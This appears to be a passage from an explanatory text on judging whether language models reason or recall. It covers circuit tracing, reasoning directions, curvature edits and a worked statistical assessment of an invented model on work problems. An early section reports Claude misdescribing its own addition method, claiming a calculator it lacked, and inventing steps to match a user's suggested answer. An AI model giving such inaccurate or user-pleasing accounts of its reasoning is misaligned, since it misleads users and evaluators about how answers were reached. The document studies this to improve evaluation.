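A component can also be reused in a larger calculation. For (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 would normally favour the answer 9, but other features indicated that a multiplication was still to come, and the model answered 27. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) deliberately produced such reuse by copying the addition circuit of a small model into a larger one and training the larger model mostly on subtraction. The larger model then used the circuit for both addition and subtraction.

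### What the model says it did

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it. In their view, the mismatch arose because the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations but developed its own way of adding separately, without any description of it.

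Chi and colleagues treated students' explanations as evidence of understanding. If a model explained the typing problem in terms of rates, that would show it can describe the rate method, but would be weak evidence that it had used that method.

Steps a model writes before its answer can be more informative, because the model can use them as it continues. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the traced computation matched Claude's written reasoning. But when a problem required the cosine of 23,423, Claude wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the researchers found no sign of a real calculation.

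In another version of the cosine problem, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Claude worked backwards and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Claude changed its written steps to reach the new one. In the square-root problem, changing the suggestion didn't change the result. An assessor can make this comparison without looking inside the model.

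### Between stored answers and a general procedure

The arithmetic cases don't divide neatly into memorised and general.

| Network | What produces the answer | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition, early in training | Stored answers | Studied pairs |
| Modular addition, late in training | Rotation by angles | Nearly all pairs, but only modulo 113 |
| Llama3-8B | Many narrow numerical rules | Many calculations with numbers up to 1,000 |
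| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Size estimate and last-digit rules | Sums, and some dates and tables |

Claude's rule for 6 and 9 is a memorised fact, like the 6 + 9 = 15 that a child uses in column addition. The new problems a solver can handle depend on the facts and rules it has stored and how flexibly it combines them. A collection of narrow rules can also pass a test with new numbers that a single solution template would fail.

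### A direction for reasoning

Some researchers have tried to separate recall from reasoning across a whole model instead of one task at a time. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared hidden states at the end of two kinds of question. Some questions called mainly for reasoning, such as GSM8K problems, and others for memory, such as the capital of a country. The direction is the difference between the averages:

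r = average hidden state (reasoning) − average hidden state (memory)

The researchers studied four families of models with 7 to 9 billion weights. For MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic subjects, GPT-4o rated how much reasoning each question needed. In Llama3-8B, these ratings correlated at 0.84 with the position of the hidden states along r.

Hong and colleagues added a multiple of r to the hidden states to test whether the direction affects answers. This raised accuracy by 0.9 to 15.5 points on the reasoning questions in MMLU-Pro and by 0.8 to 4.1 points on GSM8K. Moving the hidden states in the opposite direction hurt performance more on *GSM-Symbolic*, which changes the numbers in GSM8K problems, than on the original problems. They suggest that the models had partly memorised the originals. But new numbers may also make a problem more sensitive to any change to the hidden states.

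More seriously, the labels describe the questions, not how a model answers them. A model that has memorised a GSM8K solution may still represent the question as a mathematics problem. The direction could therefore reflect the questions' subject or wording as well as the model's method.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) measured this problem in Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. A single direction separated 200 mathematics problems from 200 factual questions of similar length with 99.75% accuracy. A classifier that used only the words in the questions reached 96%.

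Nabi also compared the model with a version that had undergone reinforcement learning. A direction still sorted the questions almost perfectly in the new version, but it differed from the original one. The cosine between the two averaged 0.45 across the layers, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. An assessor who applies a direction found in one version of a model to the next may therefore get misleading results. The study covers one small model and one trained version, and Nabi didn't test whether altering either direction changes the answers.

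### Removing the parts that few texts use

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) separated a model's weights by curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. If a direction has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 texts, its average is 1. A direction with a curvature of 50 for one text and 0 for the rest averages only 0.05, even though it is vital to that text. Directions with low average curvature are therefore good candidates for memorised material, while shared skills should depend on directions with high average curvature.

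The researchers divided the weight matrices into components, each linking an input pattern to an output pattern, and estimated

average curvature ≈ λ × μ

Here μ measures how strongly the input pattern occurs, and λ measures how sensitive the loss is to the output pattern. The researchers then removed low-curvature components from three of OLMo-2 7B's 32 layers and tested the model again.

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
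|---|---|
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Finding facts in a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

On one GSM8K problem, the damage affected the model's final addition but not its plan. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original and correctly found 80 and 160, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The researchers note that not all of its answers stayed this close to the original, so most of the others may not show such a clear split between planning and arithmetic.

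The drop in arithmetic performance is consistent with the model using many narrow rules, but it doesn't show that the model had memorised the answers. Merullo and colleagues point out that rarely used weights could also hold a precise mechanism, such as the one Kantamneni and Tegmark describe. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, so it removed more than the ability to recite memorised text.

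Curvature is less informative about individual items. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) applied a related measure to image generators. The measure could detect that a model had begun memorising its training images, but it couldn't pinpoint when this started or show how often the model had copied a particular image.

### How much researchers can trace

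With these methods, Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases from these successes. Even in those cases, they say they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Their interpretable copy doesn't reproduce the original model exactly. It also takes the behaviour of the attention heads as given, so it couldn't show why Claude attended to the user's suggested answer in the cosine problem.

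Claude 3.5 Haiku was also a lightweight model from 2024, and most of the other models in these studies were far smaller than today's strongest. Tracing requires access to a model's internal activity, which outside assessors usually don't have for commercial models. Each traced graph covers only one token. One graph is enough for the answer to 36 + 59, but a 10,000-token solution would need 10,000 graphs and an account of how the steps fit together.

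## Reaching a verdict on one problem type

Suppose a developer reports that a model solves 97% of two-worker problems like the one about Ann and Florence, and an assessor wants to know whether the model has a general procedure for them. The model, its scores, and the scores of the human comparison group are invented, but the method and the arithmetic would be the same for a real model.

### The claim and the predictions

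One testable claim is that when two people work at constant speeds, the model calculates each person's contribution from that person's own speed and time. If so, it should solve problems with the three changes that Reed and Bolstad used: unequal hours, a partly finished job, and a speed given only relative to the other worker's. The claim doesn't cover a third worker or a speed that varies during the job. The broader claim that the model "understands work problems" is too vague to test, because almost any result could fit it.

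The assessor writes down predictions before running any test, because almost any result is easy to explain afterwards. The template gives a predictable wrong answer to each changed problem, but the assessor also predicts how often each kind of solver will be right. A solver that relies on the template might still solve some changed problems, for instance because it has stored another template for a common change, so its predicted score is 20%. A solver with the general procedure will make some slips, so the assessor predicts 85%, the model's accuracy on questions that need the same arithmetic but don't resemble work problems. For problems with all three changes, the predictions are about 1% (0.20³) for the solver that relies on the template and 61% (0.85³) for the one with the general procedure.

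In the last test set, the assessor invents a rule that people who share a room each work at three-quarters of their usual speed. Ann and Florence then need 4 hours 27 minutes, but the template still gives 3 hours 20 minutes. The claim doesn't cover this kind of problem, so a failure would not refute it, though a success would show that the procedure extends further than claimed.

| Test set | Predicted with template | Predicted with general procedure | Observed |
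|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Fresh names and numbers | 95% | 96% | 95% |
| One structural change | 20% | 85% | 80% |
| Three changes | 1% | 61% | 50% |
| Invented rule | 5% | 70% | 72% |

### How far the results shift the odds

To weigh a result, the assessor compares how probable it is under each explanation:

new odds = old odds × P(result if procedure) / P(result if template)

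The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. Ten successes on problems with fresh numbers multiply the odds in favour of the general procedure by (0.96/0.95)¹⁰, or about 1.1. Three independent successes on changed problems multiply them by (0.85/0.20)³, or about 77. An assessor starting with even odds would be 53% confident in the procedure after the ten successes with fresh numbers, and almost 99% confident after the three on changed problems. Shifting the odds as far as those three do would take about 415 successes on problems with fresh numbers.

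A failure also changes the odds substantially. Its likelihood ratio is 0.15/0.80, or about 0.19, so two successes and one failure multiply the odds by only 3.4.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to tests in which people try to make a model produce harmful output. If an attack works 90% of the time on both safe and unsafe models, its result is no evidence about which kind the tester has. Suppose instead that it works 90% of the time on unsafe models and 10% on safe ones, and that an unsafe model answers one ordinary test prompt in 1,000 harmfully and a safe model one in 2,000. One failed attack is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 harmless answers to ordinary prompts.

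The factor of 77 depends on the assumed success rates, as the next table shows.

| Success rate with template | Success rate with procedure | Three successes multiply the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85% | 4,913 |
| 20% | 85% | 77 |
| 40% | 85% | 9.6 |
| 60% | 85% | 2.8 |
| 20% | 60% | 27 |

The 20% is the weakest of these assumptions. A model trained on enough textbooks could easily have a stored solution for unequal hours, and if the figure were 60%, the three successes would be weak evidence. The starting odds also matter. An assessor who initially thought the template 100 times more likely than the procedure would be only 43% confident in the procedure after updating by a factor of 77.

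The calculation also assumes that the three successes are independent. If they came from one question with three sets of numbers, a model that solved the first version would probably solve the other two. If solving the first guaranteed solving the others, the three would count as a single success and multiply the odds by 4.25.

### Why 1,000 problems can count as 182

The one-change set in this assessment has 1,000 problems, made up of ten versions of each of 100 question templates. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* gives the usual correction for such groups, which comes from the statistician Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys:

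effective number = n / (1 + ρ(B − 1))

Here n is the number of problems, B is the number of versions per template, and the correlation ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between templates rather than within them. If ρ is 0.5, the effective number of problems is 1,000/5.5, or about 182, and the margin of error around the 80% score grows from 2.5 to 5.8 points either way. Writing 100 versions of each template instead of ten would raise the effective number only to 198, whereas doubling the number of templates would raise it to 364.

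The correction can be large in real tests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Treating the ten versions of each problem as a group raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points, so the 2,500 questions gave only about as much precision as 700 independent ones. In DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled.

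The effective number also depends on what the assessor is estimating. In an experiment in *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), the same 1,000 rows of data were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating the median and about 621 for the 95th percentile.

An assessor can avoid estimating ρ by resampling the templates:

1. Draw 100 templates at random from the 100, allowing repeats.
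2. Average the scores on all ten versions of each template drawn.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

Drawing single problems instead would treat the ten versions as unrelated and make the range too narrow.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, resampled templates in this way to re-examine *GSM-Symbolic*. Only eight of the 20 models they re-tested showed a statistically significant difference between the original questions and the new versions. The new versions also contained larger numbers on average, and after accounting for this, the difference was no longer significant for four of the eight.

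Mirzadeh and colleagues reported significant differences for nearly all their models, but their test treated each model's score on the 100 original questions as exact. They accept that the results would not be significant under a test that allows for uncertainty in both scores, though they don't think extensive statistical testing adds much to the paper's main point. Some of the non-significant drops may still be real, since 100 questions are too few to detect a small drop reliably.

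*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual formula for error bars when a test set has fewer than a few hundred items. If a model solves 20 problems out of 20, that formula gives a margin of error of zero, yet a model with a true success rate of 86% would get a perfect score about one time in 20.

### When the tests disagree

The imaginary model's 80% on one-change problems is an average of very different scores.

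| Change | Question templates | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Relative speed | 30 | 90% |
| Partly finished job | 30 | 91% |
| Unequal hours, difference stated | 20 | 88% |
| Unequal hours, starting times given | 20 | 40% |

In a problem of the last kind, Florence starts typing at 9 o'clock and Ann at 10, and they finish together. So Florence works an hour longer than Ann, and the answer for Ann is still 2 hours 40 minutes.

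The likelihood ratio alone would have hidden this weakness, because it shows only which explanation fits better. The 400 problems with unequal hours count as about 73 independent problems, of which the model solved 64%, or 47. Given the predictions of 20% and 85%, this result multiplies the odds in favour of the procedure by more than 40 billion. But a solver with a true success rate of 85% would score this low less than once in 10,000 tests, so neither explanation fits well.

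The weakness also explains the score on problems with three changes. If half of those problems give starting times, multiplying the separate scores gives 0.90 × 0.91 × 0.64, or 52%, close to the observed 50%. Combining the changes therefore seems to add little difficulty.

The model may fail on problems with starting times because it can't work out the hours, or because it can but uses the template anyway. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a similar dispute about letter puzzles. Models did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet, and some took this as evidence that the models can't reason by analogy. Others replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions, which the models did poorly without a tool.

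The assessor can settle such a dispute by testing the suspected skill separately. When asked only how much longer Florence works than Ann, the model is right 98% of the time. About seven in ten of its wrong answers to the full problems are the ones that following the template would produce. When the assessor adds the sentence "They do not work for the same length of time", the model's score rises from 40% to 83%. The model evidently has the procedure but often fails to use it when the wording looks familiar. This would also explain why it did better with the invented rule, which makes it clear that something is unusual.

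Changing the format can help identify other causes. Długosz and colleagues found that the drop for Phi-2, a small model, was no longer significant when it wrote a program to do the calculations, which suggests weak arithmetic. Another model, Gemma 2B, improved when the worked examples listed the given quantities under a heading, perhaps because it had trouble keeping track of what each number referred to. The researchers present these explanations as hypotheses, but they show why a single verdict on language models would be misleading.

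### Choosing people for comparison

Reed and Bolstad's students are a poor comparison for the model. The model scored 95% on fresh problems and 80% on changed ones, while the students who had only the simple example scored 82% and 36%. But those students had studied one solution, and a model may have trained on thousands. Their scores show what a beginner can learn from one example, not how far a practised solver's skill extends.

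People who already solve about 95% of the problems with fresh numbers are a better match. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* recommends giving people and algorithms the same trials and recruiting enough participants who are new to the task. Here, participants should be new to the test problems but not to the problem type. If such people solve 84% of the problems with starting times, the difficulty of those problems alone can't explain the model's 40%.

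People and models also have to get matching instructions. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people beat models at handling deeply nested sentences. The people had been given training and feedback, while the models got no examples. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

Errors reveal more than scores in such a comparison. *Embers of autoregression* points out that many tasks have one right answer and many wrong ones, so accurate solvers will look alike whatever methods they use.

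Human answers can also expose faults in the test. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave 117 people questions from nine published tests, and the participants agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time on average. Those tests covered subjects such as irony and morality, where opinions differ. Work problems have answers that anyone can calculate, so disagreement among competent solvers would suggest ambiguous wording.

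### Judging the steps or the answers

Nwadike and colleagues consider accuracy alone weak evidence of reasoning, and they rank evidence by level. Reporting only answers is level 0, showing the model's written steps without testing them is level 1, and checking the steps is level 2. At level 2, they propose reporting both the average share of valid steps in a solution and the share of solutions in which every step is valid. A solution with one invalid step out of four would count as 0.75 in the first measure and 0 in the second.

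A model may write valid steps without using them to produce its answer, so they also recommend changing a step to see whether the answer changes too. If the assessor changes Florence's rate from 1/5 to 1/4 in the written solution to the original problem, a model that uses this step should answer 2 hours 51 minutes. If it still answers 3 hours 20 minutes, it probably didn't use the step. Nwadike and colleagues accept that written steps can misrepresent a model's computation, but they see this as a problem to measure and reduce.

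How much checking the steps adds to checking the answer depends on the task. In *PRO-Step* (2026), a model searched documents for answers after training that rewarded only final answers. Of its solutions that reached the right answer, 40.3% had at least one flawed step. But *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that correct answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare in mathematics, where a faulty argument seldom leads to the right number. Such answers were common when models had to choose the better of two responses, where a guess is right half the time.

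Checking steps is also error-prone. The automated judges in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) correctly graded 69.5 to 93.8% of flawed solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but only 41.6 to 67.8% of those that ended in a right one. Step scores from such judges are meant to supplement the final answer, but they partly depend on whether that answer is right. For work problems, an assessor can avoid this by having a program check the arithmetic.

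A more basic objection is that following a template also produces valid steps on familiar problems. A solver that copies the solution to the typing problem when answering the one about Bob and Jim's house will get full marks for every step. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) likewise notes that checking steps doesn't test whether the reasoning changes when the evidence does.

Changing a problem can also expose a faulty process, even when only the answer is checked. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions errors that cancel out as a reason to look beyond answers. For example, a solver who swaps the two typists' rates still gets 3 hours 20 minutes on the original problem, but with Florence's extra hour gets 3 hours instead of the correct 2 hours 40 minutes.

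For this claim, answers to changed problems are the main evidence, and the steps are most useful for explaining failures. If the imaginary model writes h for both workers in its wrong solutions, that supports the view that it is following a template. But the assessor shouldn't insist on the textbook equation, because a model could deal with Florence's extra hour first and then use the typists' combined rate. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a method can be general without being the one people use.

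### Wording the verdict

The assessor should state which problems a verdict covers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Accuracy on the wider population is more uncertain because the test contains only a sample of it. The assessor's claim is about two-worker problems in general, so the margin for the one-change set is the 5.8 points based on 182 effective problems. That margin applies only to problems like those the 100 templates represent.

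The verdict should also name the version of the model and the conditions of the test, since a different prompt or a shorter limit on written reasoning could change the scores. For the imaginary model, it could read:

> When allowed to write out its steps, this version of the model usually calculates each worker's contribution separately. It solved 88 to 91% of problems with a relative speed, a partly finished job or a stated difference in hours. It solved only 40% when it had to infer the difference in hours from starting times. In those problems it often assumed equal hours, although it could work out the difference when asked directly. We did not test problems with three or more workers, or with speeds that vary during the job.
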